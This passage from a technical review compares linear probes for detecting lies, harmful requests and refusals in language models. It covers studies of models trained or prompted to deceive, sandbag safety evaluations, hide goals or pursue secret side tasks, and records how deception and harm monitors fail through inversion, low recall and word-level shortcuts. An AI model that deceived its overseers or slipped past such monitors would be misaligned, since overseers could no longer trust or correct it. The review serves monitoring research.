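The set-up also differs from ordinary probing in two ways. First, EleutherAI always subtracted the scores within each contrast pair and averaged over paraphrases, and reported that at least the subtraction was often necessary for good performance. Second, its probes read activations at the answer token, but the models were fine-tuned only to produce an answer at the end of the prompt. The contrast-pair activations were therefore somewhat unlike those from fine-tuning, which may have lowered all three scores.

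### How far the results carry over

Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals has a similar design, and its results suggest that the success in middle layers is less dependable. When the prompt stated the secret bit, ally-trained probes in a 32-layer Llama model already had an AUROC of 0.000 for truth at layers 18 to 21, so the inversion can begin near the middle of a model. It starts at different depths in different model families.

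The results were worse when the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In Gemma-2-9B, an ally-trained probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at the layers Jayabahu sampled, so none of those layers would have produced a useful monitor. In Qwen2.5-14B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.285 at layer 40, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 from layer 32. The two models, which were following instructions, answered 73% and 86% of the allies' questions correctly and deceived rivals in 55% and 64% of cases. Jayabahu tested only logistic regression, so it is unknown whether a difference-of-means probe would have detected the truth in these models.

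Jayabahu also compared models trained to deceive with models prompted to deceive, which bears on whether fine-tuning makes falsehoods unusually easy or hard to detect. In Llama-3.1-8B, an ally-trained probe scored 0.000 when reinforcement learning had taught the model to deceive, and at least 0.985 when a prompt had instructed it to. But the prompted model also deceived less reliably. In other model families, Jayabahu could compare trained and prompted models that both always told allies the truth and always deceived rivals. At the answer position, the score was 0.000 for both. How consistently a model deceives may therefore affect the score more than whether it was trained or prompted to, though the matched comparison covers few models.

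The quirky models are small by current standards, and all predate 2024. They give false answers depending on a name in the prompt, following one rule per task. A model that has learned what "Bob" would say may be imitating a character without intending anyone to believe the answer, so its false answers are not clearly lies under the MASK benchmark's definition.

Bob's addition rule in the example also makes the probe's task easier because the model has to compute the correct sum before it changes the first digit. A model that repeats a prepared cover story does not need to work out the truth at that moment, so its activations may contain much less information about the truth for any estimator to find.

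## Detecting deception in a model's own replies

In most of the tests so far, the model either read a statement someone else had written or chose between two answers. But a monitor has to score the model's own whole replies, where the lie may be one clause in a plausible excuse. Such replies are harder to label, and few studies directly compare estimators on them.

### Apollo's probe

The best-known test is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using the kind of paired conversations that Bajwa and Poesio later reused. Both conversations in a pair contain the same unfinished true fact, but one puts an honest instruction before it and the other a deceptive one. The difference in activations between the two is meant to capture the model's intention to finish the fact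 deceptively.

The training set therefore contains no lies. It also has the aliasing problem that Jayabahu describes, because "instructed to deceive" and "about to deceive" have the same label on every example.

The main probe is an L2-penalized logistic regression at layer 22 of 80, with scores averaged over the reply. The test scenarios include role-played characters with a reason to lie, a trading bot that conceals insider trading, and a model that deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. After correcting the threshold code, however, Cooney and colleagues measured a recall of only 73.2% on one dataset.

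Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that the probe may respond to text about deception instead of deception itself. The recall figures can't rule this out. Ordinary chat is rarely about deception, so a probe that detected only the topic could also score the deceptive replies above 99% of chat. The AUROCs are better evidence when the honest and deceptive replies come from the same scenario and so share a topic.

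Apollo compared estimators, including a difference of means. According to Bajwa and Poesio's summary, logistic regression was best at separating deceptive replies from unrelated chat, but the estimators performed fairly similarly at separating deceptive replies from honest ones.

A likely reason is that unrelated chat varies much more in subject, length and format, and the difference of means does not reduce the effect of that variation on its scores. A few ordinary replies with extreme scores are enough to raise a threshold set at 1% false alarms. The choice of estimator may therefore affect a monitor's recall more than it affects the AUROC between honest and deceptive replies.

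### The same training pairs on a smaller model

Bajwa and Poesio compared the difference of means with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 306 of these facts. Their two deception test sets differ in where the deception lies:

- In AI Liar, a salesperson assistant says that a T-shirt isn't made of cotton. The reply is identical in both versions, and only the background information makes it true or false.
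- In Apollo's role-play set, a student explains a missing assignment. The honest reply admits to poor time management, and the deceptive one invents a grandmother's surgery.

They also trained probes on flattering agreement with a user's false beliefs and tested them on a new subject, arithmetic. All probes for a given behaviour use the same layer.

| Test set | Tokens | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
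|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training pairs | Last | 0.948 | 0.996 |
| | Average | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AI Liar | Last | 0.959 | 0.818 |
| | Average | 0.992 | 0.974 |
| Role-play | Last | 0.669 | 0.554 |
| | Average | 0.654 | 0.706 |
| Flattery about arithmetic | Last | 0.879 | 0.847 |
| | Average | 0.802 | 0.825 |

The difference of means did better than logistic regression on all three new datasets when the probes used only the last token, but logistic regression did better on two of the three with averaging across tokens. A study that used only one of these methods could have found either estimator better, depending on the method.

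The last-token results on deception also show that held-out training data can be misleading. Logistic regression was ahead by 0.048 on the held-out pairs but behind by 0.115 on role-play. In the training pairs, the last token falls wherever the fact was cut off, while in role-play it ends a finished reply. Logistic regression may have relied on details of the words at those cutoffs. Averaging over the reply would dilute such details.

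Averaged logistic regression had the best role-play result, 0.706, but its lead over the averaged difference of means is less certain than the gap between the last-token probes. The 95% intervals overlap for the averaged probes (0.67–0.74 and 0.61–0.69) but not for the last-token probes (0.51–0.60 and 0.63–0.71). None of these probes would make a useful monitor for role-play. At a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged logistic regression caught 7.8% of the deceptive replies and the averaged difference of means caught 1.6%.

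The comparison also mixes the effect of the estimator with the effect of scaling, because the logistic regression uses standardized activations and the difference of means uses raw ones. Running the difference of means on standardized activations as well would have shown how much the scaling matters.

Bajwa and Poesio copied the penalty of 10 that they attribute to Apollo. If the software adds this penalty to the summed loss, as scikit-learn does, then with about 490 training replies it corresponds to a $\lambda$ of $10/490$, or about 0.02, in the averaged loss. For Gaussian classes, the equivalent ridge is $\lambda/h$, where $h$ is at most ¼, so the ridge is at least 0.08. Standardized activations have an average variance of about 1, so this ridge is large enough to limit how much the probe amplifies low-variance directions. If the software averages the loss instead, a penalty of 10 makes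 the probe almost a difference of means on standardized activations. In either case, the result is weak evidence about lightly penalized logistic regression.

Apollo's logistic regression scored 0.964 on role-play with the 70B model, far above the 0.706 here. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason. Results from Cooney and colleagues lend this some support. They tested an Apollo-style probe on prompted lies in 31 models, and it tended to do better on the more capable ones. However, they used validation scores to choose among difference of means, logistic regression and a small neural network. Their "Apollo probe" therefore refers to a training set and a procedure, and its results don't show how the estimators compare.

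### Liars' Bench and probes that rank lies backwards

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on a wider range of lies, which open-weight models generated themselves. They classify lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. The lies include:

- **Instructed deception**, where the prompt asks for a lie.
- **Convincing game**, where the model has to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
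- **Gender secret**, where fine-tuning teaches the model the user's gender and the model denies knowing it.
- **Harm-pressure choice**, where the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question on biosecurity or cybersecurity because the context is harmful.
- **Harm-pressure knowledge report**, where the model denies knowing how to do something hazardous.
- **Soft trigger**, where a fine-tuned model underperforms on reading questions when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase.

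Apollo-style probes had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of these settings. Detectors did especially badly when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. For instance, when a model says it doesn't know the user's gender, the transcript looks the same whether or not that is true.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several estimators on four of these datasets with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They added 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of honest and deceptive replies, to the benchmark's training data. For this comparison they used only fabrications (direct false claims), not omissions or exaggerations.

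Two of their methods restrict or modify a linear classifier. Truth2D first projects the activations onto a truth direction and a polarity direction, following Bürger and colleagues. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) repeatedly fits a linear classifier and removes its direction from the activations. The AUROCs at two depths in the model were:

| Test set | Depth | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Truth2D | INLP |
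|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 20% | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| | 66% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gender secret | 20% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| | 66% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 20% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| | 66% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge | 20% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | 66% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
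| Average | | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The averages can't be used to rank the estimators because all four are below 0.50, the average for a random score. An AUROC of 0.13 shows a strong signal with the wrong sign. On the knowledge reports at 66% depth, the difference of means has the highest score only because its ranking is less strongly reversed than the others. An operator can't correct the sign for each dataset without labelled lies of that kind.

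The gap of 0.065 between the unrounded averages of logistic regression and the difference of means also depends almost entirely on one result, the convincing game at 66% depth. Without it, their averages are 0.42 and 0.40. The convincing game is the only dataset on which any of these probes transferred well at both depths, so it is the only reasonable basis for comparing them. Logistic regression clearly won there, by 0.14 at one depth and 0.40 at the other, but the comparison covers only one model and one kind of lie.

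The individual rows tell us more about the training data and the layer than about the estimator. On the harm-pressure choices, changing the layer changed every probe's result by about 0.3, while the estimators differed by at most 0.02 at either layer. On the knowledge reports, all four estimators gave inverted results. Some feature that distinguishes lies from truths in the training data must go with the opposite label there, and it dominates regardless of how the estimator weights it.

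Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. An accidental difference in tone could also explain the reversal, because the lies in this dataset are cautious denials and the honest replies admit to dangerous knowledge. A probe that scores a cautious tone as honest would therefore rank them backwards. Much the same reversal appeared in the original benchmark with Llama 3.3 70B, where one probe scored 0.12.

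Moustafa and colleagues also varied the kind of lie in the training data, using only logistic regression. At 20% depth, exaggerations worked best for the convincing game, fabrications for the harm-pressure choices, and omissions for the knowledge reports. For gender secrets, leaving out DolusChat worked best. A mixture of all three kinds never worked best.

Moustafa and colleagues' upper-bound probe averaged 0.93, but it isn't a fair upper bound for the other four methods, which score the original reply. They trained it on part of each test set and used activations from a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. Its high score shows that the model's activations separate the classes after that question, but not that a probe on the reply could do so. When they trained a follow-up probe on the ordinary training data instead, it averaged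 only 0.41.

### Components computed from personas

If a probe learns the wrong features from training on one dataset, one remedy is to choose its direction before using that dataset. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) used personas to choose the direction. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2-3B and repeated the tests in Llama 3-8B.

For the deception axis, they wrote instructions for eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. They also included the default assistant. Their method has four steps:

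1. Have the model answer the same ten questions as each persona, under two versions of each instruction. The questions concern whether to disclose something awkward, such as past problems when handing over a project.
2. Average the activations at layer 14 over each reply, and then over each persona's replies. This gives one vector per persona.
3. Subtract the mean of all the persona vectors and compute their principal components.
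4. Project each activation from an ordinary deception dataset onto the first few components, and fit a logistic regression to those few numbers.

This is a different use of principal components from running PCA on individual replies, because averaging removes much of the nuisance variation first. In the two-coordinate example of truth and formality, suppose that each persona's vector averages 20 independent replies, and that half the personas are honest. The class gap still contributes $\delta\delta^\top/4$ to the covariance, but the nuisance variation falls to a twentieth:

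$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{20}\begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.11 & 0.10 \\ 0.10 & 0.11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top component is now $(0.995, 0.099)$. Its AUROC on single statements is 0.81, compared with 0.71 for PCA on individual statements and 0.83 for the difference of means. But averaging can't remove a nuisance feature that varies with the persona. If spin doctors always write more formally than whistleblowers, the component still includes formality.

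The first component cleanly separated the honest personas from the deceptive ones. Mahadik and Skapars tested it as a probe on five deception datasets (AI Liar, Apollo's role-play and three sets from *Liars' Bench*). The first component and the difference between the two groups' mean vectors transferred most consistently, while later components were less reliable. This is unsurprising, since the researchers chose the personas to differ in honesty, so both methods estimate much the same direction.

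For most pairs of training and test datasets, logistic regression on persona components transferred better than logistic regression on raw activations. The gains were largest where the raw probe transferred poorly. Results got worse for some probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on, and for a few transfers that were already strong. The paper shows the margins only in heatmaps and gives no average in the text. Some test sets are small. AI Liar has 40 test examples, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08.

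The main deception plot uses only the first component. A logistic regression on that one number can set a threshold and reverse the ranking of replies, but it can't otherwise change the ranking. The gains in that plot therefore mean that a fixed direction from 15 personas often transferred better than a direction fitted to hundreds of labelled replies.

However, the raw probes may have been weaker than necessary. Mahadik and Skapars trained them on only 120 to 599 deception examples, with scikit-learn's default penalty and no standardization. Their controls included random directions and each dataset's own components, but not a heavier penalty or a difference of means on the raw data, either of which could have captured some of the same gain.

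Unlike the best selection of components by Yoo and Skapars, the persona method needs no labels from the test domain.

Mahadik and Skapars found a similar benefit for flattery. The flattery datasets form two groups, and probes transfer well within each group but poorly between them. An axis built from both deceptive and flattering personas also improved many transfers between deception and flattery.

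### Difference-of-means probes in a contest

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes for the contest, most of them difference-of-means probes. They often did well on the development data but fell towards chance, or inverted, on the contest's hidden datasets. EleutherAI later ran five of its saved probes on a wider collection of datasets, and each had a statistically significant inversion on at least one new dataset.

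Inversion is therefore not specific to logistic regression. The difference of means may still invert less often, but the contest can't show this, because EleutherAI didn't fit matched logistic regressions.

Its final entry averaged an AUROC of 0.945. A version that used only the text and a separate, smaller judge model averaged 0.926, so most of the performance didn't come from activations. The entry used a linear probe only when the transcript involved tools and the judge found no factual claim to check.

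That probe had unusually good training labels. Its direction was the mean activation on replies where the model was told to lie and did, minus the mean on replies where it was told to lie but stayed honest. Both groups had the same instruction, so the probe couldn't separate them by detecting the instruction, as a probe trained on Apollo's pairs can.

Other results also suggest that the training data matters. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan et al., 2026) trained probes with instructions aimed at particular types of deception. On every dataset, at least one of these probes beat the baseline. Identifying that probe requires labelled examples from the dataset, so an operator without them will probably benefit less.

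Training a detector on a model's own lies doesn't ensure that it generalizes to new kinds of lie either. Researchers at Anthropic collected such lies in 12 settings and fine-tuned the models themselves to detect them. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. A fine-tuned model is far more flexible than a linear probe, so the poor transfer isn't just a limitation of linear estimators.

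### What the model is taken to believe

Every AUROC here depends on which replies are labelled as lies, and those labels depend on what the researchers think the model believes. The shortage of confidently labelled examples that Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe therefore matters a great deal.

Even a clear definition can produce odd labels. *Liars' Bench* counts a statement as deceptive if the model believes it is false. EleutherAI gives an example in which a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The benchmark labels this reply deceptive, although it could hardly mislead anyone.

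Fine-tuned models are also a problem because training may change a model's belief or teach it only a fixed response. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They tested the gender-secret models on new tasks, such as translations where the grammar depends on the user's gender. The *Liars' Bench* version, which should believe the user is male, assumed a male user in 49% of cases. Even a model with that belief wouldn't reveal it every time, but this result is weak support for treating every denial as a lie.

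Random labelling errors make estimators look more alike without changing their order. Suppose that a share $e$ of the labelled lies are really honest replies and receive scores like other honest replies. A probe with a true AUROC of $A$ then has a measured AUROC of

$$(1-e)A + \frac{e}{2}.$$

If $e$ is 0.2, true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 become 0.82 and 0.74.

Systematic labeling errors can reverse the ranking of estimators. Suppose researchers tell a model to lie 100 times, it lies 80 times, and they label all 100 replies as lies. If the comparison set contains only honest replies, a perfect lie detector scores 0.90, but a probe that detects the instruction scores 1.00. Kumar's labels also follow the instruction, so an estimator that picks up the instruction more efficiently would appear to be the better lie detector.

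In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reduce the uncertainty about a model's beliefs by training mainly on falsehoods that contradict something stated earlier in the conversation, so the transcript shows what the model should believe. They also accept two other kinds of evidence: the model gives the true answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or it could not have done well in training without learning the fact. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Adding more examples from the same sources improved transfer to AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task.

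Lie detection is harder to test when the model's beliefs don't appear in the transcript, even if every reply is the same. EleutherAI built a set of 120 trivia conversations in which Gemma 3 27B always says it doesn't know the answer. In half of them, it had answered the question correctly in all five earlier trials, so the denial is false. Judge models with no access to Gemma's activations reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess which questions Gemma could answer. A probe could use the same clue, detecting familiar questions rather than lies.

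Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid this clue by comparing two fine-tuned models that deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them is lying, and the best probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the models' training differs in other ways that could affect the scores. The probe is also a small transformer that uses several layers and many tokens, so its success doesn't show which linear estimator is best. Fitting the four estimators to the same training transcripts and scoring these matched denials would be a much better test of the estimators than the averages from *Beyond Liars' Bench*.

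## Detecting harmful requests, harmful intent and refusals

Requests are easier to label than lies, because whether a request is harmful depends mostly on its text rather than on what the model believes. Public collections contain thousands of harmful requests. But researchers have compared estimators less carefully on harm than on truth. On true and false statements, the difference of means and logistic regression transferred about equally well on average, and LDA, at least without shrinkage, transferred worse. A search of arXiv papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares all three on the same harmful requests and reports their recall at a low false-positive rate. Most of the evidence on harm concerns the training data, the choice of token and the way a probe combines tokens.

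### The refusal direction

The best-known direction in this area is a difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) for 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful instructions from four public collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

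Arditi and colleagues took activations at the template tokens that chat software adds after each user message to mark where the model's reply begins. These tokens are the same for every request, so their activations differ only because of what the model has carried forward from the request. For each template token and layer, the researchers subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. They kept the direction with the most useful effect on the model's refusals, not the one that best separated the two sets of instructions, so the procedure does not optimize the direction as a detector.

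The refusal direction is computed from instructions labeled "harmful" and "harmless". It could represent either harmfulness or refusal, because the models refused nearly all harmful instructions and usually complied with harmless ones. This is almost the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu describes, which no choice of estimator can fix. The two sets of instructions also come from different collections, so the direction may partly reflect differences in phrasing.

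### Why a refusal probe is not a harm probe

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need requests on which the two differ. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. The method first computes two reference clusters of activations, one from refused harmful requests and one from accepted harmless ones. It then checks which cluster the unusual requests are closer to, at two tokens:

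| Request | Closer cluster at the last token of the request | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token, just before the reply, cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. A probe trained at the later token would therefore tend to miss harmful requests that the model would answer, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. It would also flag harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

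Another possible explanation for the pattern at the later token is that the model misjudged how harmful these requests are, in which case the activations there could still represent harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues reject this explanation based on experiments that steered the model along each direction. They also examined the other template tokens and neighbouring tokens in the request, but only the last token of the request showed the harmfulness pattern in all their models, so moving a probe by a few tokens can change what it detects.

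Refusal may not have a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and finds that they differ. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across risk categories, while harmfulness directions were less consistent. The two findings are compatible if models refuse requests in all the risk categories on safety grounds.

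Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It compares an activation $x$ with the mean harmful activation $\mu_1$ and the mean harmless activation $\mu_0$. At one layer, its score is

$$\cos(x, \mu_1) - \cos(x, \mu_0) = \frac{x}{\|x\|} \cdot \left(\frac{\mu_1}{\|\mu_1\|} - \frac{\mu_0}{\|\mu_0\|}\right),$$

and the detector averages this over all layers. Each layer's score is thus a difference-of-means probe with the activations and the class means scaled to length one. On harmful requests phrased persuasively, Latent Guard had an accuracy of 75% with a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

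### Whether activations add anything to the text

A detector that uses a model's activations should do better than one that uses only the words of the request. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, using 15 models and 38 detectors, including Latent Guard, logistic regression, a small neural network and a projection like that of Arditi and colleagues. They tested the detectors on harmful and harmless requests that had been reworded, framed persuasively or wrapped in jailbreak-style text.

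They also measured whether each detector tracks the request's harmfulness or the model's decision to refuse. Their main statistic uses only requests that one of two models, A and B, refuses and the other answers. It has three steps:

1. Use A's activations to score these requests, and compute the AUROC for separating those that A refused from those that A answered.
2. Do the same with B's activations and B's refusals.
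3. Add the two AUROCs and subtract 1.

If both detectors depended only on the text, and in the same way, they would rank the requests identically. Since A refused exactly the requests that B answered, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would then imply 0.3 for B, and the statistic would be zero. If each detector predicted its own model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.73, the statistic would be 0.46. For comparison, the probability that a model's reply begins with a typical refusal word gives 0.45 on one test set and 0.49 on another.

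The results confirm Zhao and colleagues' distinction between the two tokens but show that it is less useful for monitoring. At the end of the request, the signal was largely independent of each model's decision, but a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only weighted counts of words and word pairs, ranked harmfulness better than the original Latent Guard in every model. Logistic regression and the neural network did about as well as classifiers trained on the same examples with sentence embeddings, numerical summaries of a text produced by a separate, smaller model. Persuasive framing also misled the detectors at this token, and they caught fewer harmful requests than the model itself refused.

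Detection was better just before the reply. With the threshold set to produce as many false alarms as the model's own refusals, the detector caught 44% of harmful requests, while the refusals caught 32%. Part of the gain came from replies that the automatic label had counted as compliance even though they hedged, gave a harmless version of the answer or refused in unusual words. The signal also follows the model's decision about whether to answer, so a detector of this kind can pick up a near-refusal but can't catch a harmful request that the model would readily answer.

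Logistic regression seems to have done better than Latent Guard at the end of the request. This is only weak evidence that the difference of means is the worse estimator for harm, because Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar chose the layer and penalty for logistic regression by cross-validation, while the original Latent Guard averages every layer without tuning. They also cite Schwarz (2026), in which AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when harmful and harmless requests were on the same topic. Topic is the easiest thing for any of these estimators to detect, and most public datasets don't control for it.

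### Probes that learn words and formats

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* that harmful-request probes can generalize poorly to new datasets. They trained linear support vector machines on the last token's activation at the last layer of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out examples from the same sources, but between 0% and 43.4% on harmful requests from other datasets.

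Each of these new test sets contains only one class. Accuracy on a harmful set is therefore the recall, and the error on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, is the false-positive rate. Rearranged in this way, some of the results are:

| Model | Harmful training set | Share of harmless Dolly flagged | Share of HarmBench flagged | Share of AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
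| | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these results. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly instructions than of harmful HarmBench requests. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of Dolly instructions but no HarmBench requests, so a stricter threshold, such as one that flags 1% of Dolly, would also miss every HarmBench request.

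The format of the training data is a likely cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe can separate them by detecting questions rather than harm. The harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench are also mostly instructions, so such a probe would score them as harmless.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short phrases. These classifiers reached 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%, on held-out data from the training sources. This shows that the words are enough to separate the training classes, though not that the probes use them.

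In the second, more direct experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests to make them harmless but kept their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the same versions to change their structure, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them, so the probes had relied heavily on how the requests were phrased. Some of this improvement may have come from GPT-4o's style, if its paraphrases resemble the harmless training examples more closely.

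Individual words also affected the probes' predictions. On harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes had false-positive rates of 40% to 80%.

The choice of classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4B, Wang and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a neural network with 100 hidden units. All three classifiers had 99.0% accuracy on held-out training data and about 23% to 30% on the rewritten harmless requests. Wang and colleagues didn't test a difference of means or LDA. Probes at the first, middle and last layers all transferred poorly. First-layer activations contain little more than the words themselves, yet probes trained on them already had 94% to 98% accuracy on held-out data.

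The models had the information the probes missed. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether a request was safe, they were at least 96.5% accurate on every dataset. The probes could fit their training data without that information, because harmful and harmless requests in it never shared a format. Asking whether a request is safe may also make the information easier to find at the last token, as a question about lying did when Ichmoukhamedov and Martens added it to the end of every dialogue.

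*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports somewhat better results. On requests designed to defeat keyword matching, its linear probes clearly beat classifiers that use only the words in the request. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A threshold set on one dataset didn't transfer to another.

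Moving a probe to a related model was less of a problem. In four model families, a probe trained on the base model kept a similar AUC on that model's reasoning and chat successors, even though further training had rotated the harm direction by up to 35 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.82).

### LDA against the difference of means on harmful prompts

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) comes closest to a matched comparison. It applies LDA and the difference of means to last-token activations of harmful and safe prompts. LDA's F1 score was 0.5 to 0.8 points higher out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. On balanced data, this gain means roughly 5 to 8 more prompts classified correctly per 1,000.

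The paper argues that LDA reduces the influence of differences in length, wording and rhetorical style among harmful prompts, and that the LDA direction should therefore transfer better. This is plausible when new prompts vary in the same ways as the training prompts. But the small gain in F1 is weak evidence for it, given LDA's poor transfer on truth.

Regularization mattered far more than the choice between the two estimators. Without it, LDA's F1 fell by up to 27 points when there were few training examples, as classical theory predicts. The LDA that wins this comparison is regularized. F1 also depends on a single threshold, so we can't use it to tell which estimator would catch more harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate.

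### Pooling in high-stakes probes

A monitor must combine thousands of token scores into one decision, and studies of probes for practical use mostly compare ways of doing this. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. This category is broader than malicious intent, since it includes a patient's urgent medical question.

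They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples written by GPT-4o, using layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six outside datasets. They compared six pooling rules:

- the average score over all tokens
- the highest token score
- the last token's score
- the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens
- a weighted average in which tokens with higher scores count for more ("softmax")
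- a weighted average in which a second learned direction sets the weights ("attention")

All six probes learned their weights by gradient-based training, so the results don't show how logistic regression compares with the difference of means or LDA. Attention, softmax and the plain average did best and differed little from each other, while the last token did consistently badly. This agrees with Bajwa and Poesio's results on high-stakes conversations.

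The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on the six datasets, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. A high AUROC is compatible with low recall at such a strict threshold. If the scores in both classes were Gaussian with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.916 would correspond to $d' = \sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.916) = 1.95$. A 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean low-stakes score, so recall would be $\Phi(1.95 - 2.33)$, or about 35%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

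The probes' performance dropped most on Mental Health, a dataset of social-media posts. They did worse there than almost all the language-model monitors, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. Single words could also mislead the probe. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Still, the probe far outperformed a TF-IDF classifier on the outside datasets, so it had learned more than a list of alarming words.

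Better training data again helped. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new sources clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook the best prompted language model. One weakness of the study is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes.

### Production probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe research at Google DeepMind that informed probes now running in Gemini. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short, and set the thresholds on separate validation data without any long prompts. They then measured errors on several kinds of new data:

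| Probe | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 70.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 3.0% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Attention, highest average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.4% |

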